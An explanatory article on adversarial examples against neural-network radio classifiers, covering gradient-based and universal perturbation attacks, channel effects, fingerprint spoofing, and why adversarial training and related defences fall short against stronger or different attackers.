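# Certified defences against adversarial examples for wireless machine learning, and the limits of adversarial training and statistical defences

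## How do radios use learned classifiers, and how can a weak signal fool them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The problem became known through image recognition, but it also affects radio. Receivers increasingly use neural networks for tasks that engineers once handled with hand-designed signal processing, such as recognising how a transmitter encodes its data, telling apart devices of the same make, or working out from Wi-Fi signals what a person in the room is doing. An attacker can change the network's input without breaking into the receiver, because whatever a nearby transmitter sends is added to the legitimate signal.

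Engineers have proposed several kinds of defence, including training the network on attacked signals (adversarial training), testing or filtering incoming signals for statistical traces of an attack, and proving, for a given received signal, that no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's answer. Only the proof provides a certificate. The evidence for adversarial training and statistical defences comes from experiments, and it covers only the attacks tested.

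### From I/Q samples to a modulation label

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave, and the rule it follows is called its modulation. QPSK, for example, switches the carrier among four phases to send two bits at a time, while QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to send four. The receiver compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency and records two numbers each time it samples, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. Each pair, called an I/Q sample, is a point in a plane whose distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase.

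Modulation classification means identifying a signal's modulation from a short run of these samples, with no help from the transmitter. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), it began as a military technique and is now used in surveillance of illegal signals, the internet of things, emergency communications and tuning cellular networks. Older methods compute statistics chosen by an expert. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) instead fed raw I/Q samples to a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input. They compared it with classifiers built on 32 expert features at different signal-to-noise ratios (SNR, the ratio of signal power to noise power in decibels, where 10 dB means a factor of ten). On noisy signals, the network outperformed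 them by 2.5 to 5 dB of SNR. Above about 5 dB of SNR, the two approaches performed alike.

The standard test case, a dataset called RML2016.10a, dates from the same year. O'Shea and West (2016) describe how they simulated its signals in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. The digital transmitters send the works of Shakespeare, the analogue ones send a podcast episode, and a simulated channel then adds clock drift, frequency drift, fading and Gaussian noise. The dataset holds 220,000 windows of 128 I/Q samples each. Each window is labelled with one of 11 modulations and one of 20 SNR levels, from −20 dB to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, and there are 1,000 windows for each combination. A window enters the network as a 2 × 128 array of real numbers, 256 in total.

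VT-CNN2, the usual network for this dataset, has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. It outputs one score per modulation, and its answer is the modulation with the highest score. *SurReal* (2019), a paper on complex-valued networks, reports that VT-CNN2 has 2,830,491 adjustable weights. Researchers commonly train it on half the windows, so it has about 25 times as many weights as training examples.

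Both the network and the data are dated. O'Shea and West had tuned VT-CNN2 on an earlier dataset but not yet on this one. DeepSig, the company that now hosts the early RadioML datasets, keeps them for historical and educational use and recommends real recordings for new work. Attack researchers still use the network and the data at least partly because both are public. Even without an attack, accuracy falls well short of 100%. *Robust and Fast Automatic Modulation Classification with CNN under Multipath Fading Channels* (2019) reports peak accuracies of 88.5% and 90.7% for two networks on a ten-modulation version of the data. Some of the remaining errors come from the signals themselves. The eight phases of 8PSK include the four of QPSK, so a short 8PSK window can be indistinguishable from QPSK, and two of the analogue modulations look alike whenever the speaker pauses.

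### Measuring a perturbation

Write x for the 256 numbers in a window and δ for the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The usual measure of the perturbation's size is its ℓ2 norm,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₂₅₆²).

The square of a perturbation's L2 norm is its energy, which a transmitter has to supply. The norm is therefore a natural choice for radio, as Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. The attack budget is the largest norm the attacker is allowed in an analysis.

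Sadeghi and Larsson also introduced two power ratios that later papers adopted. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the ratio of the perturbation's power to that of the receiver noise, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the ratio of the perturbation's power to that of the legitimate signal. In decibels, PSR = PNR − SNR. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a PNR of 0 dB and a PSR of −10 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible when its PNR is 0 dB or less, because it is then no stronger than the noise.

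Decibels describe power and the norm describes amplitude, so converting one into the other involves a square root:

‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ = 10^(PSR/20).

At a PSR of −20 dB, the perturbation has one hundredth of the signal's power and one tenth of its norm. At −10 dB it has 0.32 of the signal's norm, and at −40 dB one hundredth. O'Shea and West describe scaling each window to unit energy, which makes these norm fractions equal to the perturbation's norm. The window also contains noise, however, which shifts the PSR. At an SNR of 10 dB, the signal makes up ten elevenths of the energy and the shift is only 0.4 dB, but at 0 dB half the energy is noise and the shift is 3 dB.

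### How the gradient yields an attack

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the scores favour a wrong answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The tool is the gradient ∇L, which lists how fast the loss grows as each of the 256 input numbers increases. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L.

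With a norm budget of ε, the right-hand side is largest when δ points along the gradient, and the loss then rises by about ε‖∇L‖₂. Random noise of the same norm changes the loss far less, because a random vector in 256 dimensions has a typical component of only 1/√256, or one sixteenth, of its length along any given direction. As long as the linear approximation holds, a jammer that transmits plain noise would need about 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to change the loss by the same amount.

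The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea in a single step, moving every input number by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient: δ = ε·sign(∇L). This limits the largest change to any one number, whereas the fast gradient method, a variant common in wireless papers, keeps the gradient's proportions and limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the total perturbation back whenever it goes over the budget. PGD can therefore follow curvature in the loss that a single step misses. These methods can also target a particular wrong label by decreasing the loss for that label instead of increasing the loss for the true one. Tests of modulation classifiers, such as those in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), often also include the Carlini–Wagner attack,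 which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer.

All of these methods need the exact window that the receiver is about to classify, which a radio attacker rarely has in time. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is one fixed signal that fools the classifier on many different inputs. To compute it, Sadeghi and Larsson take the gradient for each window in a sample, scale each gradient to length one, and stack the gradients in a matrix. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the gradients vary most, and scale that direction to the budget. With 50 windows at an SNR of 10 dB, the calculation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image recognition.

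Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the classifier's structure and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks them, but can train a substitute network for the same task and rely on transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others. An adaptive attacker knows the receiver's defence and designs the attack to overcome it. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) raised this possibility early, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, noting that an attacker can compute new perturbations against a network that has already undergone adversarial training.

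### The first attack on a modulation classifier

Sadeghi and Larsson's letter on modulation classification, released as a preprint in August 2018 and published in a journal in February 2019, started this line of research. Their white-box attack on VT-CNN2 refines the single gradient step. For each wrong modulation, it computes the gradient towards that label, then uses repeated halving to find the shortest step in that direction that changes the classifier's output. It then selects the modulation whose step needs the least power.

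At all three SNR levels plotted, a perturbation about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still cut accuracy considerably. The universal perturbation needs more power, as expected, because it is not tailored to each input. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, however, it halved the network's accuracy and did much more damage than Gaussian jamming of equal power.

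They then tested an attacker who didn't know the network. They computed a universal perturbation for a substitute network with a quite different structure, made only of fully connected layers, and shifted the perturbation in time by a random amount before adding it to VT-CNN2's input. It worked about as well as the white-box universal perturbation, so the attacker needed neither VT-CNN2's weights nor precise timing.

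These results are strong evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about attacks over the air, because every experiment put the perturbation directly into the network's input, exactly as designed. A transmitted perturbation would change shape before it reached the classifier.

### What the channel changes

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, put the channel into the problem. If the legitimate transmitter sends x and the attacker sends δ, the receiver obtains

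H_tr x + H_ar δ + n,

where n is noise, H_tr describes the path from transmitter to receiver and H_ar the path from attacker to receiver. Both are diagonal matrices of complex numbers, with one coefficient per I/Q sample that scales the sample and rotates it in the I/Q plane. The perturbation in the classifier's input is now H_ar δ, and the attacker controls only δ.

Scaling weakens the attack. In the urban setting that Kim and colleagues simulated, the attacker is ten reference distances away, and that distance multiplies the amplitude by about 0.002 before random shadowing and fading. Rotation can even reverse the attack's effect. If the channel turns every sample by the same angle φ, the term δ·∇L that drives the attack is multiplied by cos φ. A quarter turn cancels it, and after a half turn the perturbation pushes the network towards the right answer. If the channel rotates samples by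 different angles, their contributions partly cancel. The attacker's budget limits ‖δ‖₂, the size of the perturbation sent, but the classifier's answer depends on ‖H_ar δ‖₂, the size of the perturbation that arrives.

Kim and colleagues tested this on RML2016.10a with VT-CNN2, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box attack, sent through the channel without any allowance for it, left accuracy close to its unattacked level at low PNR. The obvious repair is to divide each sample of the perturbation by its channel coefficient so that the intended shape arrives. This did not work well either, because it spends most of the power on the samples that the channel passes worst. The better design multiplies by the complex conjugate of the coefficient:

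δ ∝ H_ar* ∇L.

Multiplying the perturbation by the channel's conjugate undoes the channel's rotation and puts the power where the channel is strong. If the loss is treated as linear, this also raises it as much as possible for a given transmit power. Perturbations of this form reduced accuracy sharply. The untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, beat the other attacks at most of the PNR values tested because it can move in any direction, while a targeted attack has only ten labels to choose from.

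This attacker knows the classifier, the received window, the channel, and the timing needed to line up with the transmitter's signal. Kim and colleagues relaxed the first three assumptions in turn. Not knowing the exact channel weakened the attack more than not knowing the exact input. An attacker who knew the channel and had 40 previously collected windows did better than one who knew the input but only the statistical distribution of the channel. The black-box results are less alarming than in the earlier work. When the substitute network had one more layer than the receiver's and the attacker did not know the channel, the attack at high PNR was about as effective as the one that ignored the channel.

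A perturbation designed for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. An attacker can target both with a single broadcast by adding the channel-corrected gradients for the two receivers and searching for one direction that works against both. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when it fooled both classifiers, and by that measure the joint design beat a weighted sum of two separately designed perturbations at every PNR. The best weights were equal when the two channels had the same statistics, and two to one in favour of the weaker channel when the other had twice the variance. All these results come from simulations. The same paper proposes randomized smoothing as a certified defence.

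### Attacks on device fingerprints

Radio fingerprinting classifiers share the weakness of modulation classifiers. They identify a device by tiny manufacturing flaws in its oscillators, mixers and amplifiers, which leave traces in every packet it sends. Some engineers want to use fingerprinting to authenticate cheap devices that cannot run heavy cryptography. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded packets from commercial transmitters for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio protocol, and trained three types of network to tell ten devices apart. Without an attack, each network identified the correct device more than 92% of the time.

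White-box attacks on the convolutional network needed very little power. At a PSR of −54 dB, where the perturbation has about a 250,000th of the signal's power, FGSM made the network misidentify 87.2% of packets and PGD 96.2%. Making the network attribute packets to one chosen device took far more power. PGD succeeded for 71.6% of packets at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB.

In the most demanding test by Ma and colleagues, the attacker had a different set of devices and a different type of network, and could start the perturbation only after detecting the packet. A universal perturbation at −18 dB still caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%), while noise of the same power caused errors in about 0.4%. The packets were real, but the researchers added the perturbation digitally to a processed spectrogram, the time-frequency picture that their networks take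 as input, and did not transmit it. Their PSR therefore measures power in the spectrogram and is not comparable with a PSR for I/Q samples. The experiment also does not show that an attacker could produce the same change in the spectrogram by transmitting a signal.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, make this complaint about most earlier work on fingerprinting, and add that perturbations large enough to imitate a chosen device tend to corrupt the data in the packet. Their attack on Bluetooth devices generates a new packet instead of starting from a small perturbation. It uses captured packets to estimate eight hardware flaws of the target device, such as its frequency offset and the imbalance between its I and Q channels, and then gives the new packet those flaws and whatever content the attacker wants. They tested it both over the air and by direct injection,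 without access to the victim's receiver or classifier, and report targeted success rates more than 80% above existing methods. A bound on ‖δ‖₂ does not describe this attacker, who sends the whole signal, so there is no clean signal from which to measure δ.

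## Why does adversarial training fail against stronger attackers?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier with perturbed inputs and their correct labels. It is the usual benchmark for new defences in radio classification, and it generally raises accuracy under the attack used in training. It does not guarantee robustness to other attacks, because the classifier learns only from the perturbations that the training algorithm finds.

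### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training windows small. Adversarial training replaces each window's loss with the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. For modulation classification, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *SafeAMC*, write the objective as

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, N is the number of training windows and yᵢ is the true modulation of window xᵢ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem for a single window. The outer minimum is the defender's problem over all of them. With a budget of zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

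In practice, a program alternates between the two problems. It takes a training window, runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed window, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. It repeats this for every window in the training set, and goes through the whole set many times. It must recompute the perturbations on each pass because the weights have changed. With seven PGD steps per window, as in SafeAMC, adversarial training needs about eight gradient computations for every one in ordinary training.

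Many wireless papers use a simpler objective that mixes clean and attacked inputs:

L_mix = γ L(x, y; θ) + (1 − γ) L(x_adv, y; θ).

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) set γ to 0.5 in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, so clean and attacked windows count equally in the mixed loss. A change in the model's weights can improve the min-max objective but worsen the mixed loss. For example, if a change lowers the loss on an attacked window by 0.3 and raises the loss on the clean window by 0.4, the min-max objective improves by 0.3 and the mixed loss gets worse by 0.05. The mixed loss therefore protects clean accuracy but sacrifices some robustness.

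Neither objective produces a proof, because no practical algorithm finds the inner maximum exactly. PGD returns some perturbation δ̂, and all that is certain is that

L(x + δ̂) ≤ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ).

The loss has many peaks as a function of the perturbation, and PGD can stop at a low one even with white-box access. Accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the best attack with the same budget. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, justify testing with white-box attacks by saying that these give an empirical upper bound on how far performance can deteriorate. White-box attacks give that bound only if they find the worst perturbation, which neither of the two attacks in the paper is guaranteed to do.

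### When the attacker has more power

Even a perfect solution of the inner problem would not guarantee robustness to perturbations above the training budget. For example, training at a PSR of −20 dB on windows scaled to unit energy limits the perturbations to a norm of 0.1. An attacker at −14 dB has four times the power, which doubles the norm to 0.2. In free space, an attacker gains those 6 dB by halving the distance to the receiver.

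The margin is the score of the correct modulation minus the highest score of any wrong one. Suppose the margin is 1.2 for a clean window, and the worst perturbation lowers it by 0.8 for every 0.1 of norm. At the training budget of 0.1, the margin is still 0.4 and the classifier is correct. At the attacker's budget of 0.2, the margin is −0.4 and the classifier is wrong. The training objective doesn't penalise this error because it never includes a perturbation that large. In 256 dimensions, the region covered by training is only 2⁻²⁵⁶ of the volume open to the attacker.

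The accuracy a real classifier loses in this situation depends on the network. Maroto and colleagues trained and tested two networks at several attack strengths on RML2018.01a, a larger successor to RML2016.10a with 24 modulations and 1,024 I/Q samples per window. One network was a variant of VT-CNN2 and the other was a ResNet, a deeper design with shortcut connections that skip some layers. The attacks limited how much each input number could change (an ℓ∞ limit) and used seven PGD steps in training and twenty in testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Accuracy is low even without an attack, perhaps partly because the data include signals with an SNR as low as −20 dB.

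| Network | PSR in training | No attack | Attack at −25 dB | Attack at −20 dB | Attack at −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | ordinary training | 45.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| VT-CNN2 variant | −20 dB | 37.2 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| VT-CNN2 variant | −15 dB | 32.4 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| ResNet | ordinary training | 60.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet | −20 dB | 36.1 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
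| ResNet | −15 dB | 31.2 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 28.1 |

The VT-CNN2 variant trained at −20 dB loses almost half its remaining accuracy when the attack grows by 5 dB, falling from 25.1% to 13.7%. The ResNet loses only 4 points. An attack that exceeds the budget therefore does not always cause a collapse, but only a test could show this for the ResNet.

Training on stronger perturbations helped the VT-CNN2 variant under every attack in the table. It did not help the ResNet, which scored slightly lower at −15 dB after training at −15 dB than after training at −20 dB. No training can overcome a perturbation that in effect changes the signal's modulation. On RML2016.10a, Maroto and colleagues found that a perturbation at −20 dB can be strong enough to turn a QAM16 signal into a QAM64 signal or the reverse. The original label is then no longer correct, and even the best possible classifier can only guess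 between the two.

Adversarial training can also fail when its budget is much larger than the attacker's perturbation. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler trained VT-CNN2 on clean windows and on FGSM perturbations of one fixed size, ε = 0.005, where ε is the size of the change to each number. This helped against attacks with ε of 0.001 and 0.0025. When the attacker's ε was much smaller than the one in training, however, the retrained network could do worse than the original. The min-max objective would include these weak perturbations, since they lie within the budget, but FGSM always changes each number by the full ε, so training on it covers only the clean input and one point at the edge of the budget.

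### Other norms and other attacks

A classifier can also fail against an attacker with no more power than its training assumed, because a limit on each number (ℓ∞) and a limit on total energy (ℓ2) allow different perturbations. If a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 is spread evenly over the 256 numbers in a window, each changes by 0.00625. An attacker limited only by energy can instead change a single number by 0.1, which is sixteen times the largest change allowed in training with the corresponding ℓ∞ limit. In image recognition, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 percentage points, averaged over ten models.

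The success of adversarial training also depends on which attack generates the training perturbations. DeepFool is an attack that estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. In tests by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, it cut VT-CNN2's accuracy to 17.3% at an SNR of 16 dB. A defence trained on FGSM perturbations improved accuracy under DeepFool by only 8% at SNRs above 0 dB. After retraining on DeepFool perturbations, the same defence reached 57% accuracy at high SNR. The architecture and data were the same, so the difference came from the attack used in training.

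More recent work supports this. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet on ten-step PGD perturbations, using the 10 dB part of RML2018.01a, as a baseline for their denoiser. Against types of attack the baseline had not met in training, at the higher attack strengths, the denoiser's accuracy was at least 1.4 times the baseline's. Under PGD itself, it was at least 1.2 times the baseline's. The comparison does not show how the denoiser would perform against an attacker who takes it into account.

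Engineers can train a classifier on more kinds of attack. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* generates training perturbations with several attack methods and several substitute networks, and combines the resulting loss with the loss on clean data. But the set of attacks used in training is still finite, so an attacker can use a method outside it.

### Hidden gradients and overfitting

Some classifiers appear robust only because the attack used to test them cannot get useful gradients, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if a receiver rounds every input number to a coarse grid before classifying it, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the input. Perturbations that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing gradients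 for a smooth approximation of the rounding or for a substitute network.

Adversarial training with a single-step attack can create a similar effect without any rounding. For example, the loss along the gradient's direction may rise to a peak at a norm of 0.04 and fall again by the budget of 0.1. A one-step attack jumps straight to 0.1, where the loss is low, while an attack that advances by 0.01 at a time finds the peak. Training against only the one-step attack favours weights that produce this loss shape, because they lower the training loss as effectively as real robustness would.

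Adversarial training can fail completely under a stronger attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods at four budgets on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. At the three smaller budgets, N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds random noise, came within about a percentage point of ten-step PGD training under a strong suite of attacks. At the largest budget, the network trained with N-FGSM classified none of the attacked images correctly, while the one trained with PGD classified 4.13% correctly, which is still of little practical use.

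Multi-step training can also overfit in the ordinary sense of fitting its training examples better than new ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an image classifier trained with ten-step PGD and tested with twenty-step PGD. Its accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the learning rate was first reduced, at epoch 100, and then fell as training continued. Stopping early would have produced a more robust classifier than training to the end.

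Testers can look for signs of masking by comparing attacks. A multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack with the same budget, and a white-box attack should do at least as much as one transferred from another network. If the weaker attack does more damage, the stronger one is probably failing to find effective perturbations. *Auto-ART* includes an automatic check for masking, which flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 64% to 100%.

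### The cost in clean accuracy

In the table above, adversarial training at −20 dB reduces the ResNet's accuracy without an attack from 60.8% to 36.1%. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share p of windows arrives with a −20 dB perturbation. Adversarial training then loses 24.7 points on the clean windows and gains 14.8 points on the attacked ones, so it improves average accuracy only if p exceeds 24.7/39.5, or about 63%. For the VT-CNN2 variant, which loses 8 points and gains 20, the threshold is about 29%. The threshold is lower if errors under attack are especially harmful, but ordinary training is better for a receiver that is rarely attacked.

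Maroto and colleagues offer some evidence that adversarial training teaches a network useful features. They simulated signals in 16 digital modulations and computed FGSM perturbations meant to make each signal look like BPSK, which uses two opposite phases. With an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations moved the received points in seemingly random directions. With an adversarially trained network, they moved the points towards the two that BPSK uses, much as an attack on a statistically optimal classifier would. An attacker then has to change features that distinguish the modulations, which tends to take more power.

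### An attacker with many perturbations

The attacks described so far compute a perturbation for each window. A universal perturbation is more practical over the air, but if it is a single fixed waveform, a receiver can measure and subtract it, or train on it until it has no effect. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) avoided this by training a neural network to generate a different universal perturbation each time.

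The generator G takes a random input z and outputs a perturbation G(z). The attacker chooses its weights to solve

max_G E_z [ Σ_x L(x + G(z), f(x)) ],

where the sum runs over signals in the attacker's own data and f(x) is the target's answer to the unattacked signal. The expectation over z makes the generator produce perturbations that work on average over all its random inputs. During training, the program also rotates each perturbation by a random phase, because a real attacker could not align its carrier with the transmitter's. If a perturbation exceeds the power limit, the program scales it down.

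Two further constraints make the attack harder to counter. The first rewards the generator for a large ℓ2 distance between successive perturbations, so that knowing one reveals little about the next. The second makes the perturbations resemble Gaussian noise. Bahramali and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the generator's output from Gaussian samples, and they penalise the generator, with weight α, when the discriminator succeeds.

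The discriminator's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is about 0.5 for guessing, was close to 1 without the penalty. It fell to 0.61 with α = 50, which weakened the attack slightly, and to 0.53 with α = 500, which weakened it much more but still left it doing considerable damage. The perturbations can therefore have nearly the same shape as Gaussian noise, at least to a discriminator with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. A receiver might still detect them by the power they add, which the comparison leaves out because the Gaussian samples had the same mean and spread as the perturbations. At the PSR tested, −6 dB, the perturbation has a quarter of the signal's power and exceeds the noise whenever the SNR is above 6 dB.

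The attack had three targets. The first was an autoencoder link, in which neural networks replace the transmitter's encoder and the receiver's decoder. Here the attack was meant to raise the block error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly. The second was a modulation classifier of the VT-CNN2 type, on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The third was a neural receiver for OFDM, which is used in Wi-Fi and 4G and spreads data over many narrow subcarriers (64 here). On undefended systems, the generator clearly outperformed a single universal perturbation only against the autoencoder link. It was slightly better against the OFDM receiver and no better against the modulation classifier. An attacker who trained the generator on a substitute network did a little less damage than one who knew the target.

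The generator attack's advantage over a single universal perturbation appeared once the targets had defences. In the adversarial training that Bahramali and colleagues tested, the defender knows the structure of the attacker's generator but not its weights. The defender trains a similar generator on the same data, adds its perturbations to the training set, and retrains the target model. At a PSR of −6 dB, the attack still raised the autoencoder's block error rate by four orders of magnitude, while a single universal perturbation had hardly any effect on a receiver trained against it. On the OFDM receiver, at a PSR of −10 dB, the attack multiplied the bit error rate by nine, and the single perturbation again had almost no effect.

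In the subtraction defence, the receiver estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the incoming signal. It can make this estimate from pilots, known signals that the transmitter sends so that the receiver can measure the channel. The difference between the received signal and the known pilot is noise plus perturbation. Averaging 10,000 such differences reduces the noise amplitude by a factor of 100 and leaves a fixed perturbation almost unchanged. Against this defence, the single universal perturbation reduced the modulation classifier's accuracy only from 69% to 67%. The attacker's generator reduced it to 23%, even though the defender in that case had trained a generator of the same structure to produce the estimates.

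Bahramali and colleagues examined the reasons on the autoencoder link. Without the distance constraint, averaging over pilots also worked against the generator, because its perturbations were much alike. With the constraint, the average was no longer a useful estimate of the perturbation, and the attack became effective again. A defender who had the attacker's generator, including its weights, could cancel the attack, but one who trained a separate generator made things worse. Subtracting one perturbation from an unrelated one of equal power leaves a residue with the power of both, which is 3 dB more than the attacker sent.

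These experiments show the failure of only one kind of adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from universal perturbations drawn from the defender's own generator. They did not test a classifier trained with PGD on each window at the same budget. Such a classifier might resist the generator's output better, since that output would lie within the budget. At −6 dB, though, the perturbation has half the signal's amplitude, and Maroto and colleagues found that some modulations become confusable at a fifth of that. The tests were also simulations. The OFDM signals passed through a multipath channel, in which delayed copies of a signal overlap, but the channel only rotated the perturbations by a random phase.

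### Improved versions of adversarial training

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler designed their defence for attacks whose strength differs from that used in training. A recurrent network first estimates the strength of the perturbation in the received window, choosing among ε = 0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. The receiver then passes the window to a version of VT-CNN2 trained for that strength. The estimator chose the right value 72% of the time, and the right or a neighbouring one 96.75% of the time. It most often confused clean windows with those under the weakest attack, where choosing the wrong classifier matters least.

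Under FGSM with ε = 0.005, the original VT-CNN2 was right about 10% of the time at high SNR and the two-step system about 60%. This gap is the basis for the paper's claim that the defence raises accuracy by up to 50% even when the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender. On clean windows, the system reached about 76% at high SNR and was somewhat less accurate than the original network, mostly between −10 and 10 dB. The paper tests the defence only against FGSM and DeepFool, although its own results show that PGD generally does more damage than FGSM to the undefended classifiers.

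In the paper, "perfect knowledge" means knowledge of the network trained on clean data, which the attacker steals and the defender then uses to generate perturbations for retraining. The paper describes no attack computed against the finished system, with its estimator and retrained classifiers. An attacker who knew about those could look for a perturbation that misleads both the estimator and the chosen classifier, or could use an ε above 0.005, for which the system has no classifier.

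There is another reason for caution about the 60%. According to the paper, an ε of 0.002 corresponds to a perturbation 10 dB below the signal. Power grows with the square of ε, so at 0.005 the perturbation is only about 2 dB below the signal and has more than 60% of the signal's power. It is surprising that a classifier copes so well with that much interference. This may be because FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and a network trained on many such perturbations could learn to infer the label from their pattern. An attack computed against the retrained network would show whether this happened.

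Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues address a different problem. Adversarial training works less well in the small networks that low-power devices can run. Their classifier is a transformer, a network that divides its input into segments and computes an attention map, a table of how much each segment influences the others. Under white-box PGD at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, an adversarially trained transformer with 801,675 weights was right 63.1% of the time. A compact one with 230,699 weights was right 50.8% of the time after the same kind of training.

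They therefore use distillation, in which a small "student" network is trained to imitate a large "teacher". For each training window, they compute a three-step PGD perturbation and feed the attacked window to both networks. The student's loss combines its error in classifying the modulation with the distance between its attention maps and the teacher's. The student has two layers and the teacher has four, so they compare the student's first layer with the teacher's first three and its second with the teacher's last three. Under PGD, the student scored about 13 points higher than the adversarially trained compact network, matching the teacher.

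The tests used white-box fast gradient and PGD attacks on 1,000 windows at a time, plus the same attacks transferred from two other transformers. The results pass the basic checks for gradient masking. At a PNR of −10 dB, the student's accuracy was 71.7% under the single-step attack and 8.5 points lower under PGD, so the multi-step attack was stronger. Accuracy was 80% under PGD perturbations transferred from the smaller of the two other transformers, so white-box access helped the attacker, as it should. The distilled network also outperformed an adversarially trained one on a second dataset with fading channels and impulsive noise, by 19 points for one type of fading and 9.6 for another.

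However, the attacks were weak. On RML2016.10a, the PNR ranged from −30 to −10 dB, so the strongest perturbation had a tenth of the noise power and a PSR of −20 dB. The large effects that Sadeghi and Larsson reported, including 100% misclassification, came from perturbations about as strong as the noise. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the small network would perform against an attacker with ten times the power.

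Defenders of communication links can also use a generator. Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, train an autoencoder link against a network that generates perturbations. They train the generator to raise the decoder's loss, and the decoder to keep its loss low on both clean and perturbed signals. Because the generator keeps learning, the perturbations change during training. A penalty on large gradients in both networks keeps the training stable.

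Dong and colleagues compared their generator-trained link with one that had undergone ordinary adversarial training. Both withstood white-box perturbations, the kind the ordinary method had trained on. Only the adversarially trained link had a high error rate when the perturbations came from a different decoder. It also did worse without an attack. They attribute its failure under attack to unfamiliar perturbations, but gradient masking could produce a similar result, and the paper has no test to distinguish the two. The evaluation used only universal perturbations from a single-step gradient method, so it doesn't show whether the generator-trained link would withstand a newly trained generator like the one Bahramali and colleagues used.

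### The experience of image recognition

Researchers in image recognition met these problems earlier and on a larger scale. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences whose inventors claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and the researchers designed attacks for each, defeating six completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences that held up, which largely explains its standing today.

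The episode encouraged standardised testing. AutoAttack, now the usual test, combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, and a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Liu and colleagues have since included AutoAttack, with ten iterations, in their tests of modulation classifiers.

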